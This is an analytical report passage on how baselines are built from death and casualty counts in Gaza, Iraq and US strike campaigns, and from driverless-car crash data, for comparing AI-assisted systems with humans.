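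The estimate will also be too low if some deaths, such as those in remote villages, are unlikely to reach any list, and too high if spelling mistakes hide matches between lists. It is hard to guarantee that the lists are independent, because their compilers often read the same sources. In *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan*, for example, two of the lists drew on social media.

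Jamaluddine and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, used three lists of deaths up to 30 June 2024, drawn from hospitals, the ministry's online form and obituaries on social media. Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026), in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, give the sizes of the lists and their overlaps. Applying the two-list formula to each pair shows how much dependence between lists can affect the estimate.

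| Pair of lists | Names on each | Names on both | Implied deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and online form | 22,347 and 7,581 | 2,126 | 79,700 |
| Hospitals and obituaries | 22,347 and 3,190 | 1,370 | 52,000 |
| Online form and obituaries | 7,581 and 3,190 | 548 | 44,100 |

The estimates from these pairs can't all be right. Families may have had little reason to fill in the form if a hospital had already recorded the death, which would make the first estimate too high. Families who posted obituaries may also have been more likely to fill in the form, which would make the last estimate too low.

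With three lists, researchers can allow for dependence between any two. They must still assume that there is no extra dependence involving all three at once. The number of people on none of the lists is then:

(only A × only B × only C × all three) ÷ (only A and B × only A and C × only B and C)

For Gaza, this gives (19,048 × 5,104 × 1,469 × 197) ÷ (1,929 × 1,173 × 351), or about 35,400 deaths on none of the lists. Adding the 29,271 people on at least one list gives roughly 64,700. Jamaluddine and colleagues filled in missing ages and dates, fitted several models with different patterns of dependence and averaged the results. Their estimate was 64,260, with an interval from 55,298 to 78,525. Their university's announcement, LSHTM's *Gaza*, compares this estimate with the ministry's count of 37,877 for the same period and concludes that the ministry missed about 41% of deaths.

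More than half of the 64,260 estimated deaths are of people who appear on none of the three lists, and their number depends on an assumption that researchers can't test with the lists. If some people were twice as likely to be on all three lists as the pairwise patterns predict, the unlisted dead would number about 17,700 instead of 35,400, and the total would be 47,000.

Patrick Ball, a statistician who has made similar estimates for other conflicts, told The New York Times that the study was strong but that a range from 47,457 to 88,332 might have been more appropriate than a single figure. That range covers all the models the authors considered plausible. Spagat told the newspaper that the true number was probably substantially higher than the ministry's but "a lot more uncertain" than the paper suggested.

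Dulce Rubio and colleagues object to the averaging because each model assumes a different pattern of dependence and at most one can be correct. They reanalysed the same lists with a method that handles missing ages and dates more carefully, and estimated 59,441 deaths (interval 50,708 to 68,173). They state in their abstract that the true toll exceeds the official one by about 26%, but their figures imply 57% (59,441 ÷ 37,877 = 1.57). Their interval is narrower than the earlier one, but it also depends on the assumption that there is no extra three-way dependence.

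### How closely the Gaza estimates agree

The estimates cover different periods, so it is easier to compare the share of deaths that the ministry recorded, which is its capture fraction.

| Estimate | Violent deaths up to | Total (95% interval) | Ministry's count | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaluddine and colleagues, three lists | 30 June 2024 | 64,260 (55,298–78,525) | 37,877 | 59% |
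| Dulce Rubio and colleagues, same lists | 30 June 2024 | 59,441 (50,708–68,173) | 37,877 | 64% |
| Spagat and colleagues, survey | 5 January 2025 | 75,200 (63,600–86,800) | 49,090 | 65% |
| Same survey without the highest-mortality team | 5 January 2025 | 64,100 (54,100–74,100) | 49,090 | 77% |

The ministry's count also varies between reports. The German broadcaster DW, in its report on the survey, gave it as 45,650, which is 61% of the survey's 75,200 deaths instead of 65%.

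All four estimates, and the lower ends of their intervals, are higher than the ministry's count. On this evidence the ministry probably recorded 60% to 80% of violent deaths, and its list is a better minimum than its critics suggest. Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, also cite several studies that found no evidence of systematic over-reporting. The paper's model divides the official count by an uncertain reporting rate, which can go above 1 if an analyst thinks the count might be inflated.

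### Iraq, 2003 to 2006

Researchers studying Iraq after the American-led invasion of March 2003 never came this close to agreement. *Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq* (Burnham, Lafta and colleagues, 2006), published in The Lancet, used a survey of 1,849 households. The Iraq Family Health Survey, which Iraqi ministries ran with the World Health Organization, covered 9,345 households, and its results were published in 2008. Iraq Body Count, a casualty recorder based in Britain, collected media reports of civilian deaths and added figures from hospitals and morgues.

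| Source | Violent deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Burnham and colleagues, to July 2006 | 601,000 | 426,000–794,000 |
| Iraq Family Health Survey, to June 2006 | 151,000 | 104,000–223,000 |
| Iraq Body Count, civilians only, to June 2006 | 47,668 | none |

Iraq Body Count's figure should be lower because it leaves out combatants and unreported deaths. But the two surveys were meant to measure the same thing, and their intervals don't overlap, so chance can't reasonably explain the difference between them.

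Critics of the 2006 survey first focused on how its interviewers chose homes. According to the published description, interviewers picked a main street at random, then a residential street crossing it, then a house, and continued to neighbouring homes until they had 40 households. Johnson, Spagat and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in Epidemiological Studies of Conflict Mortality*, argued that this favoured homes near busy roads, where car bombs, markets and patrols made life more dangerous. Under assumptions they considered plausible, the survey would overestimate deaths about threefold. Correcting for this would reduce its estimate from 601,000 to about 200,000, which is within the Iraq Family Health Survey's interval.

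Burnham and colleagues replied that the journal had printed a shortened description and that their teams had also included streets that didn't cross a main one, but they didn't publish enough detail for others to check this. Spagat, who helped develop the charge of main-street bias, now faces it over Gaza. However, he and his colleagues have released their data, so Zlochin could examine their interviewers' routes.

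A second set of charges concerned how the research was conducted. In 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research found that Burnham had violated its code by refusing to disclose basic facts about his methods. His university, Johns Hopkins, suspended his right to lead research on human subjects because interviewers had recorded names, against the approved protocol. In 2010 Spagat published what he considered evidence of fabricated data. Johns Hopkins had by then compared the original forms with the database and reported only minor errors that didn't affect the main results. That comparison is good evidence that the analysts in Baltimore used the forms they received, but it couldn't establish whether interviewers in Iraq had filled them in honestly.

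Defenders of the 2006 survey fairly criticized the larger one for using government employees as interviewers at a time when some Iraqis had reason to fear officials with links to militias. A family might have hidden a killing or described it as a natural death. The larger survey raised its estimate to allow for unreported deaths, but the proportion it used, about a third, was an assumption. Interviewers also couldn't visit 115 of the 1,086 areas in the sample because of the danger, and the survey estimated deaths in most of those areas using Iraq Body Count's figures on how deaths varied between provinces. Les Roberts, who worked on the 2006 survey, objected that the larger one found a roughly steady rate of violence from 2003 to 2006, although morgue and burial records showed a steep rise.

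Later evidence has narrowed the dispute. In 2010 WikiLeaks published American military logs that recorded about 109,000 deaths between 2004 and 2009. Iraq Body Count estimated that the logs contained about 15,000 civilian deaths missing from its own count. Hagopian and colleagues (2013), whose team included Burnham, surveyed another 2,000 households and estimated 405,000 excess deaths up to mid-2011, more than 60% of them violent. The 2006 survey had estimated 655,000 excess deaths by July 2006, five years earlier. The newer estimate has a very wide interval, from 48,000 to 751,000, and relies on memories of events up to eight years old. Still, together with the Iraq Family Health Survey, it makes the 2006 survey's figure of 601,000 violent deaths very hard to believe. It remains unclear how the 2006 survey went wrong and how many killings families hid from the government's interviewers.

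### When methods agree and when they don't

Agreement between two methods is most useful when they would fail for different reasons. The Gaza survey depends on whom the interviewers met, and the capture-recapture estimates depend on how names reached lists, so their agreement that the ministry missed roughly 35–40% of deaths is good evidence of an undercount. It is weaker evidence for the exact figure, because the survey's confidence interval allows a missing share from 23% to 43%, and the models Ball preferred range from 20% to 57%.

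Estimates that use the same source can agree because they share its errors. Two of the three Gaza lists came from the ministry, so capture-recapture can't show whether the ministry's names are real. Invented names would raise the estimate. In the example with lists of 600 and 500, adding 100 false names to the first list without changing the overlap raises it from 1,000 to 1,167. A critic who suspects the ministry of inventing deaths should therefore give more weight to the survey, which didn't use the ministry's lists.

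When methods disagree several-fold, as they did in Iraq, it is better to check something the rival estimates predict differently than to do more interviews of the same kind, which won't resolve the disagreement. If Gaza's ministry recorded 65% of violent deaths, about 65% of those found in a representative survey should be on its list, compared with nearly all of them if its record was almost complete. A survey that collected names and identity numbers could test this directly, as MSF did with its own staff.

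A capture fraction (the share of deaths that a count includes) may be well supported for a whole war but wrong for some of its strikes. A strike that brings down an occupied building can kill a whole family and bury the bodies, so registers and surveys are both likely to miss many of the dead. Deaths from a strike on a car in a busy street are more likely to be counted because there are bodies and witnesses. If commanders used AI mostly for strikes on occupied buildings, applying Gaza's average capture fraction of about 65% to all strikes would make the AI-assisted ones look less deadly than they were.

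## Deciding who was a civilian and who caused the death

A complete list of violent deaths in Gaza would include fighters and could include people killed by misfired Palestinian rockets, so it would not show how many civilians Israeli strikes killed. To turn a death toll into a human baseline for airstrikes, someone has to decide whether each dead person was a civilian and whose weapon killed them. Armed forces and independent groups use different rules for both decisions. For several American campaigns, the independent figures for civilian deaths are 1.5 to 70 times the official ones.

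### Who counts as a civilian

The Geneva Conventions define a combatant as someone who serves in the armed forces of a warring side. As The Conversation's *Syria and Iraq* explains, this definition doesn't fit groups such as Islamic State (ISIS), which is not the army of a recognised state, has no formal uniform and includes part-time fighters. Governments that fight these groups use their own definitions.

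*Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives death tolls for strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. It defines a non-combatant as someone whom international law forbids attacking, and excludes anyone who belongs to a warring party, takes a direct part in hostilities or is "targetable in the exercise of U.S. national self-defense". The last exclusion makes the count partly circular, because the government that chose to attack a person also decides whether it was entitled to do so.

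Membership of an armed group is hard to establish too. ODNI's analysts consider whether a person did a soldier's work for the group, gave or carried out its orders, or otherwise acted as part of it. Just Security, an American website on law and security, noted in 2016 that lawyers accept attacks on people who are directly participating in hostilities but disagree about attacking people far from any battlefield for their membership alone. A farmer who sometimes guards a checkpoint for an armed group might be killed in an airstrike on his home. He would be a combatant if membership is enough, but arguably a civilian if the test is whether he was fighting at the time.

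Under the simpler rule in Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023) on Gaza, researchers count a person as a civilian unless a source specifies otherwise. If sources disagree, they set the minimum at zero for both civilians and fighters. A strike that killed four men whom one source called farmers and another called militants would add 0–4 to both the civilian and fighter counts.

On paper, the American rule also favours civilian status in cases of doubt, since ODNI's range includes people whom analysts had too little evidence to call combatants. The two sides differ more over what evidence decides a person's status. American analysts use intercepted communications, informants and video that outsiders can't check. Airwars uses public reports, mostly local ones, which may not mention that a dead man was a fighter.

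### Men of fighting age

ODNI denies that the government treats every man of military age near a target as a combatant. But in The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*, Donald Bolduc, a retired general who headed American special operations in Africa, said that all military-age men were legitimate targets if observers saw them with suspected members of al-Shabab, a Somali Islamist group, in places that the United States classed as supportive of the group. Both accounts could be true, because ODNI was describing strikes up to 2015 and Bolduc was discussing Somalia after the Trump administration loosened the rules in 2017.

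One strike in Somalia shows how slowly the official status of the dead can change. After bombing a site near El Burr on 1 April 2018, US Africa Command (AFRICOM) announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead. Local sources said that two of the men were also civilians. The Pentagon's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which covers 2025, adds a third civilian, a teenage male. AFRICOM accepted that he was a civilian about seven years after the strike, when it had re-examined the footage with new methods and interviewed more people in response to information from civil society groups.

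The dispute over American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific is almost entirely about whether the people killed were civilians. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) counts at least 221 dead and calls the killings extrajudicial executions, because in its view law enforcement rules apply. The Pentagon calls its targets "narco-terrorists" and reports no civilian casualties in the region for 2025. Neither side denies that American forces attacked the boats. The strikes add either more than 200 civilian deaths to the human baseline or none, depending on which legal view an analyst adopts.

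### Women, children and older people as a stand-in

Lists of the dead usually give age and sex but not whether a person fought, so researchers often use women, children and older people as a stand-in for civilians. In the Gaza household survey, these groups made up 56.2% of violent deaths, or roughly 42,000 of 75,200. If none of them fought, at most 43.8% of those killed were fighters. The real share is almost certainly lower, because the 43.8% includes every civilian man of working age who was killed.

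How much lower depends on how often civilian men die compared with other civilians. Suppose, for round numbers, that women, children and older people make up 75% of Gaza's civilians. The civilian share of all deaths is 56.2% divided by these groups' share of civilian deaths.

| Civilian men's risk of death, compared with other civilians | Civilians among the dead | Fighters among the dead |
|---|---|---|
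| Half | 66% | 34% |
| The same | 75% | 25% |
| Double | 94% | 6% |

The survey can't show which row is right. Civilian men may be in more danger if they go out to find food or dig for survivors, and in less danger if most bombs fall on homes. Anyone who claims that the 56.2% proves indiscriminate bombing, or that the other 43.8% were fighters, is assuming that one row is right.

Counting only women, children and older people as a stand-in for civilians is least accurate where civilians are mostly men. In April 2025 American aircraft bombed the port of Ras Isa in Yemen. Airwars lists 81–82 men and 3–4 children among the dead, and the Pentagon has since accepted that the strike killed 80 civilians. That method would have given a count of about four.

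Changes over time can also be misleading. If a force began hitting more workplaces and fewer homes after it started using AI to choose targets, the share of women and children among the dead would fall even if the force killed just as many civilians.

### Which force caused the death

Airwars classifies responsibility for a strike as *declared* if a warring party has accepted it, *likely* if at least two sources blame the same party, and *contested* if sources blame different parties or none.

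Airwars gives a second grade for the civilian harm. *Confirmed* means the attacker has admitted it. *Fair* means two or more credible sources report it and point to an attacker. For Gaza, Airwars accepts a single source that names the attacker, because local reports often take for granted that Israel was responsible. *Weak* claims lack corroboration. Airwars *discounts* a claim if later information undermines it, for example by showing that the dead were probably fighters.

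The grades matter a lot for the total. Airwars' *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria* gave these figures for the campaign against ISIS in November 2026:

| Grade of civilian harm | Incidents | Civilian deaths reported |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or fair | 1,561 | 8,264–13,360 |
| Weak | 435 | 2,397–2,821 |
| Contested | 784 | 7,879–12,584 |
| Discounted | 229 | 693–1,076 |

Airwars uses the top row as its estimate. Leaving out the contested deaths, which are nearly as numerous, in effect assigns all of them to other forces. If the coalition caused half of them, the minimum would rise from about 8,300 to 12,200.

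Even the top row covers every member of the coalition, not only the United States. The coalition's own count doesn't separate countries either, but the Pentagon's annual report includes only casualties from weapons that American forces operated. An analyst can't get a baseline for American targeting from the coalition's total without assuming how much of the harm the allies caused.

In Somalia, the difficulty is identifying who carried out an airstrike, because several forces can conduct them and not all announce it. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* (2024) warned that Airwars was probably attributing other forces' strikes to the United States. The apparent escalation in American strikes, from 20 in 2022 to 47 in 2023 by Airwars' count, came mostly from alleged strikes, which rose from 7 to 32. Strikes that the United States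 had declared rose only from 13 to 15.

New America, a Washington think tank, read Airwars's written entries, which covered 30 alleged strikes. For 16 of the strikes, no source directly said that the United States was involved. Airwars had often inferred American involvement because the Somali government mentioned "international partners", a phrase that had indicated American help in the past. By March 2024 the phrase no longer reliably indicated American help. That month a drone strike outside Mogadishu reportedly killed more than 20 people, and security sources told The Washington Post that the drone was Turkish. AFRICOM said it wasn't responsible for the strike. It had told New America that it carried out 18 strikes in 2023.

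Emily Tripp, Airwars' director, replied that broad criteria pick up incidents that might otherwise go unreported, which Airwars then asks AFRICOM to clarify. She also said that states have a duty to declare their own strikes. Her reply gives a good reason to use broad criteria in an investigation, but a baseline should count only American strikes. In August 2024 Airwars added a category for unknown international forces.

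Misattribution affects the rate of civilian deaths as well as the total, because it adds both strikes and their casualties to the American record. Suppose American forces carried out 18 strikes that killed two civilians, or 11 civilian deaths per 100 strikes. If an analyst wrongly adds 16 strikes by other forces that killed eight civilians, the rate rises to 29 per 100, and an AI system compared with it would look safer than it should.

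Deaths caused by American strikes can also be wrongly blamed on others. New America notes that the United States has a history of passing off its covert strikes as someone else's. According to Long War Journal (2026), AFRICOM no longer gives complete information after strikes and sometimes omits the location or any estimate of casualties. In 2025 both American and Emirati aircraft supported troops in Puntland, in northern Somalia, so a local witness there might have been unable to tell whose bomb had fallen.

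Sometimes everyone agrees on who attacked but not on who was to blame. In January 2018 American-backed Somali forces attacked an Islamic school and, according to a local outlet, killed five children and a teacher. AFRICOM rated the allegation "credible" in its internal files but blamed al-Shabab for using human shields, and by early 2020 it had not publicly acknowledged the deaths. A baseline should include deaths like these if an American-backed attack caused them, whoever was morally at fault, because an AI system's record would include them.

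### How far apart the counts are

The table compares official and independent counts of civilian deaths for the same campaigns. ODNI supplied both ranges in the top row, and the other independent figures come from Airwars.

| Campaign | Official count | Independent count | Independent ÷ official |
|---|---|---|---|
| American strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, 2009–2015 | 64–116 | 200–900 | 1.7–14 |
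| Coalition against ISIS in Iraq and Syria, from August 2014, as counted in 2021 | 1,417 | at least 8,300 | at least 5.9 |
| American operations in Somalia, 2007 to February 2020 | 2 | 71–139 | 36–70 |
| American campaign in Yemen, seven weeks in 2025 | 153 | at least 224 | at least 1.5 |

The ratio is highest for Somalia, but the gap there is at most 137 deaths, compared with almost 7,000 for Iraq and Syria. Gaps also vary within a campaign. The Intercept's *Coalition Airstrikes in Raqqa Killed at Least 1,600 Civilians* (2019) reports that Amnesty International and Airwars studied the battle for that Syrian city and found more than ten times as many deaths as the United States had admitted.

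Official counts also grow for years. In 2016, the coalition acknowledged 55 civilian deaths. Its count rose to 735 by August 2017 and 1,475 by November 2026. Some of the increase came from deaths after 2016, but the coalition had driven ISIS out of almost all its territory by 2018, and reviews of old strikes have continued since. An official figure for a recent campaign is therefore likely to be too low even by the military's own standards.

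Independent groups disagree with each other too. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimated 10–58 civilian deaths in Somalia. Airwars took over its data, looked more widely at ground operations, added documents obtained under freedom of information law, and arrived at 71–139. The Columbia Human Rights Clinic reviewed three groups that tracked drone strikes and concluded from the available media reports that two of them consistently underestimated potential civilian deaths. The true number of deaths may therefore exceed even the higher of two estimates.

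### Why the military rejects reports

ODNI gives three reasons for its lower numbers. The government may have intelligence that a supposed civilian belonged to an armed group. Unlike outsiders, it can compare video and other information from before and after a strike. And terrorist groups plant false stories in the local media that some independent estimates rely on. General Stephen Townsend, who led the coalition against ISIS and later AFRICOM, wrote in 2017 that Airwars' assertions were "often unsupported by fact".

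These are reasonable grounds for doubting a particular report, but the military rejects a very large share. In one monthly update from 2017, CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, said the coalition had finished assessing 185 reports and had judged 168 not credible, three duplicates and 14 credible.

The Pentagon can reject a report of civilian deaths without finding that nobody died. Under its current rules, reviewers accept a report if American forces "more likely than not" harmed civilians. They first need the date, time and specific location, and the command may drop the case if its staff can't find a matching American operation. Either a false allegation or poor military records can therefore lead to a rejection.

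The standard of proof can also distort a total even when every individual decision is reasonable. Suppose 100 reports each describe three deaths, and each report has a 40% chance of being true. About 120 people probably died, but the official count is zero because no report meets the standard. If each report has a 60% chance of being true, the official count is 300, but the likely number of deaths is 180. Weighting the deaths in each report by the probability that it is true would give a better baseline, but reviewers would have to publish how confident they were in each report.

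Critics have found that many of the reviews weren't thorough. The Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute examined 228 official investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from 2002 to 2015. Investigators had inspected the site in 16% and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5%. The same researchers found that AFRICOM had assessed 37 reports from Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 without interviewing any civilian witnesses. AFRICOM told The Intercept that it couldn't reach places al-Shabab controlled and had other ways to assess claims.

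Lack of access doesn't explain every case. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws* reports that after an American raid in Syria, the Pentagon questioned a survivor's account without contacting the survivor. The New York Times analysed the military's documents and sent reporters to a sample of sites. It found that reviewers had dismissed many allegations with little evaluation, and concluded that the civilian toll was far higher than the Pentagon had acknowledged.

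### The Pentagon's report on 2025

The Pentagon's report on 2025 contains some of the largest civilian death tolls the Pentagon has ever accepted. It attributes 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries to three American strikes in Yemen during fighting with the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement. It counts 80 of the deaths at Ras Isa, 68 near the city of Saada and five in the capital, Sanaa. Human Rights Watch says the Saada strike hit a migrant detention centre.

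The report's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured in Saada, but the text below it reverses the two numbers. Only the table's figures are consistent with the total of 153.

For individual strikes, the official and independent figures are close. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) compares the Pentagon's figure of 80 civilian deaths at Ras Isa with its own minimum of 84. For Sanaa, the Pentagon's figure of five is higher than the three to four in Airwars' initial report. The gap between the totals of 153 and at least 224 comes mostly from other strikes. Airwars recorded at least 30 deadly incidents, while the Pentagon had accepted three and was still assessing 15. The military's numbers can therefore be quite good when it accepts a report. An analyst using an official total most needs to know how many reports are still open and why reviewers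 closed the others.

The Pentagon based its Yemen figures on intelligence, imagery and public sources. It did not visit the sites or interview witnesses, because the areas were contested. This weakens the argument that a lack of access prevents the military from confirming deaths, although a port and a detention centre are easier to document than a remote farm.

The report also acknowledges nine deaths from 2018, eight in Iraq and the teenager in Somalia. Zahn (2026) argues in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that it still omits dozens of victims from 2025. Airwars points out that the report acknowledges no harm from declared American strikes in Nigeria and Syria that year.

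### One set of strikes, two baselines

ODNI reported the number of strikes as well as the deaths, so its figures can show how the choice of source changes a comparison. Suppose a military claims that its AI-assisted strikes spare civilians, and careful investigators find 30 civilian deaths per 100 of those strikes. The human baseline is the 473 strikes from 2009 to 2015.

| Source of the human baseline | Civilian deaths | Deaths per 100 strikes | AI rate ÷ human rate |
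|---|---|---|---|
| US government, low | 64 | 14 | 2.2 |
| US government, high | 116 | 25 | 1.2 |
| Independent groups, low | 200 | 42 | 0.71 |
| Independent groups, high | 900 | 190 | 0.16 |

The same AI-assisted strikes appear deadlier for civilians when compared with either official figure, but safer by 29% or 84% when compared with the independent figures. The independent groups may not have counted the same 473 strikes, so their rates are approximate, but the error would have to be large to close the gap between the official and independent rates.

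A similar problem arose in a real argument about drones in 2016. Official data implied that campaigns relying mainly on drones killed 59 times as many civilians per strike as the bombing of Iraq and Syria, where piloted aircraft carried out most of the strikes. That comparison used the Pentagon's figure of 55 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. Using Airwars' figure of 1,595 instead reduces the factor from 59 to about 2.

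Just Security published a comparison that did not use the Pentagon's low count for only one side, counted strikes on both sides and covered the same years, 2014 to 2016. The result reversed, and civilian casualties per strike were 33% higher in Iraq and Syria. According to the article, the data were still too poor for a firm conclusion about drones, because both campaigns mixed types of aircraft and weapon. In 2009, for instance, a cruise missile from a ship killed 41 civilians in Yemen, and a comparison by campaign would attribute those deaths to drones.

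## Matching exposure and reporting rules: driverless cars

The data on driverless cars are much better than those on drone strikes, because Waymo publishes its mileage and federal rules require companies to report their crashes. But the result still depends on which crashes a researcher counts. If the researcher counts every public-road crash that Waymo reported for its driverless cars from 2021 to 2024, the cars crashed 83% more often per mile than people did. If the researcher counts only the crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, the cars crashed 68% less often. Both figures are derived from counts that Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compiled for IIHS in *Rise of the machines*.

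### Two sets of records

Most data on human crashes come from police reports. Drivers generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than a certain amount of damage, and the amount varies by state. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) lists thresholds from $300 in Arizona to $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont, with $1,000 in California and Texas. Many drivers fail to report crashes above the threshold, sometimes because they fear a higher insurance premium.

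The companies' crash reports come from a different system. In 2021 NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order that required operators of automated vehicles to report almost any physical contact. One filing described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting closer to the one police use, so a count of minor crashes spanning that date mixes two definitions.

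Researchers can correct for the difference in reporting by adding an estimate of the missing crashes to the human count, or by removing from the company's count the crashes that a person wouldn't have reported. Waymo takes the first approach for injury crashes, and Teoh and colleagues take the second. Either approach should make each count include roughly the same fraction of the crashes that occurred, which is necessary for a correct ratio.

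### Matching the miles

Teoh and colleagues used human crashes and mileage from the urban areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and only for the years in which Waymo ran driverless cars there. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways in that period, but 22% of the human crashes in the police data happened on freeways, so the researchers removed those crashes. They also removed human freeway miles, because removing only the crashes would have made people look safer than they are.

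Human mileage couldn't be separated by type of vehicle, so the human figures include trucks and buses. Passenger vehicles account for over 90% of urban miles, which limits the distortion. Time of day is a bigger problem, since 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. Waymo cites research that crash rates are generally higher late at night. If its taxis do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do, the comparison is unfair to Waymo. On the other hand, almost half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, and collisions on slow streets may be milder. Nobody has human mileage by hour or speed limit for these cities, so neither effect can be removed.

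The mix of cities hardly affects this comparison, even though Los Angeles supplies 41% of the human miles and only 10% of Waymo's. If people had driven Waymo's mileage in each city at that city's human crash rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. At the pooled human rate, they would have had 203. The ratio of Waymo's crashes to expected human crashes is 0.33 using the city rates and 0.32 using the pooled rate.

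Whether the human figure counts crashes or vehicles matters more. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A company counts its own crashed vehicles, so the human figure has to count vehicles too. Nationally, 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles, which works out to 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the first figure, taken from a government summary, would make the fleet look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

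Official mileage figures can be wrong. According to federal data, driving on Phoenix's ordinary roads fell by 18% between 2023 and 2024, while it rose by 29% around San Francisco. The number of human crashes in Phoenix barely changed, so the human crash rate there rose from 4.56 to 5.55 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the data or a change in how states report, and say their checks showed little effect on the conclusions.

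### Crashes that nobody reports

The current federal estimates of unreported crashes come from a report that Blincoe and colleagues wrote for NHTSA. An analyst would multiply a police count by the number in the last column to correct for these crashes.

| Type of harm, 2019 | Share not in police reports | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with damage only | 59.7% | 2.48 |
| Crashes with an injury | 31.9% | 1.47 |
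| All crashes | 53.2% | 2.14 |
| People with minor injuries | 33.9% | 1.51 |
| People with moderate injuries | 27.2% | 1.37 |
| People with serious injuries | 6.3% | 1.07 |
| People with severe or critical injuries, or killed | 0% | 1.00 |

These estimates are less certain than their decimal places suggest. They rest largely on a telephone survey that a contractor completed for NHTSA in 2010. The survey covered 2,299 crashes, and the weighted answers implied that about 30% of crashes went unreported, down from 47% in a similar survey in 1981. Blincoe and colleagues estimate 53% because insurance records contained many more damage claims than they expected from the survey, and they trusted the insurance records more. In the survey alone, 36% of vehicles in damage-only crashes went unreported, which gives a multiplier of about 1.6 instead of 2.5.

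The estimate for injuries also depends on an adjustment. The survey collected details only of the respondent's own injuries, so Blincoe and colleagues multiplied the unreported injuries by 1.51 to allow for other people in the car. Without that step, the unreported share would be roughly 24% and the multiplier would be 1.3. An analyst could therefore defend a multiplier of about 1.3 or 1.5 for injury crashes, but anything from 1.6 to 2.5 for damage-only crashes, which is a good reason to base a comparison on injuries. Nobody has separate estimates for the cities where Waymo operates, and people in Phoenix may well call the police more or less often than people in San Francisco.

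### How IIHS judged which crashes to count

Teoh and colleagues avoided the multipliers. They started with 1,692 records that companies had filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise, for example, each filed a report on every Cruise crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, weren't crashes, or involved a car under manual control, plus two with unusable descriptions.

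The three researchers read the company's description of each of the remaining 736 cases and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its doors. They always counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. They gave little weight to repair costs, because a slight knock can destroy a costly sensor. At least two of the three had to agree on each case, and they settled the rest by discussion.

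They judged 80 crashes reportable, 79 possibly reportable and 577 not reportable. To be cautious, they counted the possible cases as reportable, which gave 159. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these, 64 of which happened with nobody at the wheel. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in 49.96 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had about 901,500 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate.

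Almost all the sampling error comes from the 64 crashes. For a count of *n*, a standard approximation to the 95% interval divides and multiplies the ratio by e^(1.96/√*n*). With 64 crashes that factor is e^0.245, or 1.28, and the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.40, which matches the published one. The human data cover 222 billion miles, and a tenth as many would have given the same interval.

The interval does not account for the researchers' judgement about which crashes were reportable. Of the 372 crashes Waymo's driverless cars had in the sample, they classed 25 as reportable, 39 as possibly reportable and 308 as not reportable. Counting only the 25 would lower the ratio to 0.12, while counting all 372 would raise it to 1.83, the 83% excess given at the start of this section.

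Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements by looking for signs of police involvement in the records. They found such signs in 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 68% of the reportable ones. Those percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 they counted, which suggests that their method undercounted reportable crashes, although they concluded that it probably overcounted them. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the 64 becomes about 83 and the ratio becomes 0.41. That ratio could be too high, because police may come to a stranded robotaxi when they wouldn't come to a private car.

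*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reached a similar result by having a language model apply a written version of the reasonable-person test to the same kind of record. On a sample chosen to match the IIHS one, the model judged 26.8% of crashes reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for the IIHS researchers. Scaling up Waymo's 64 crashes in proportion gives a ratio of 0.39. Waymo's advantage holds in both analyses, though "about 60% to 70% fewer" describes the evidence better than 68%.

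All of this relies on reports the companies write. NHTSA can investigate the companies, and it reached a consent order with Cruise after Cruise failed to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. The wording of a report can also mislead in subtler ways. Jang compared the model's classifications of the crash descriptions with separate data on which part of each car was hit. Those data showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's classifications, based on the operator's account, matched in only seven. The IIHS finding that Waymo's cars were the main contributor to few crashes relies on the same kind of account, so it deserves less trust than the crash rate.

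### Why Waymo's own percentages are higher

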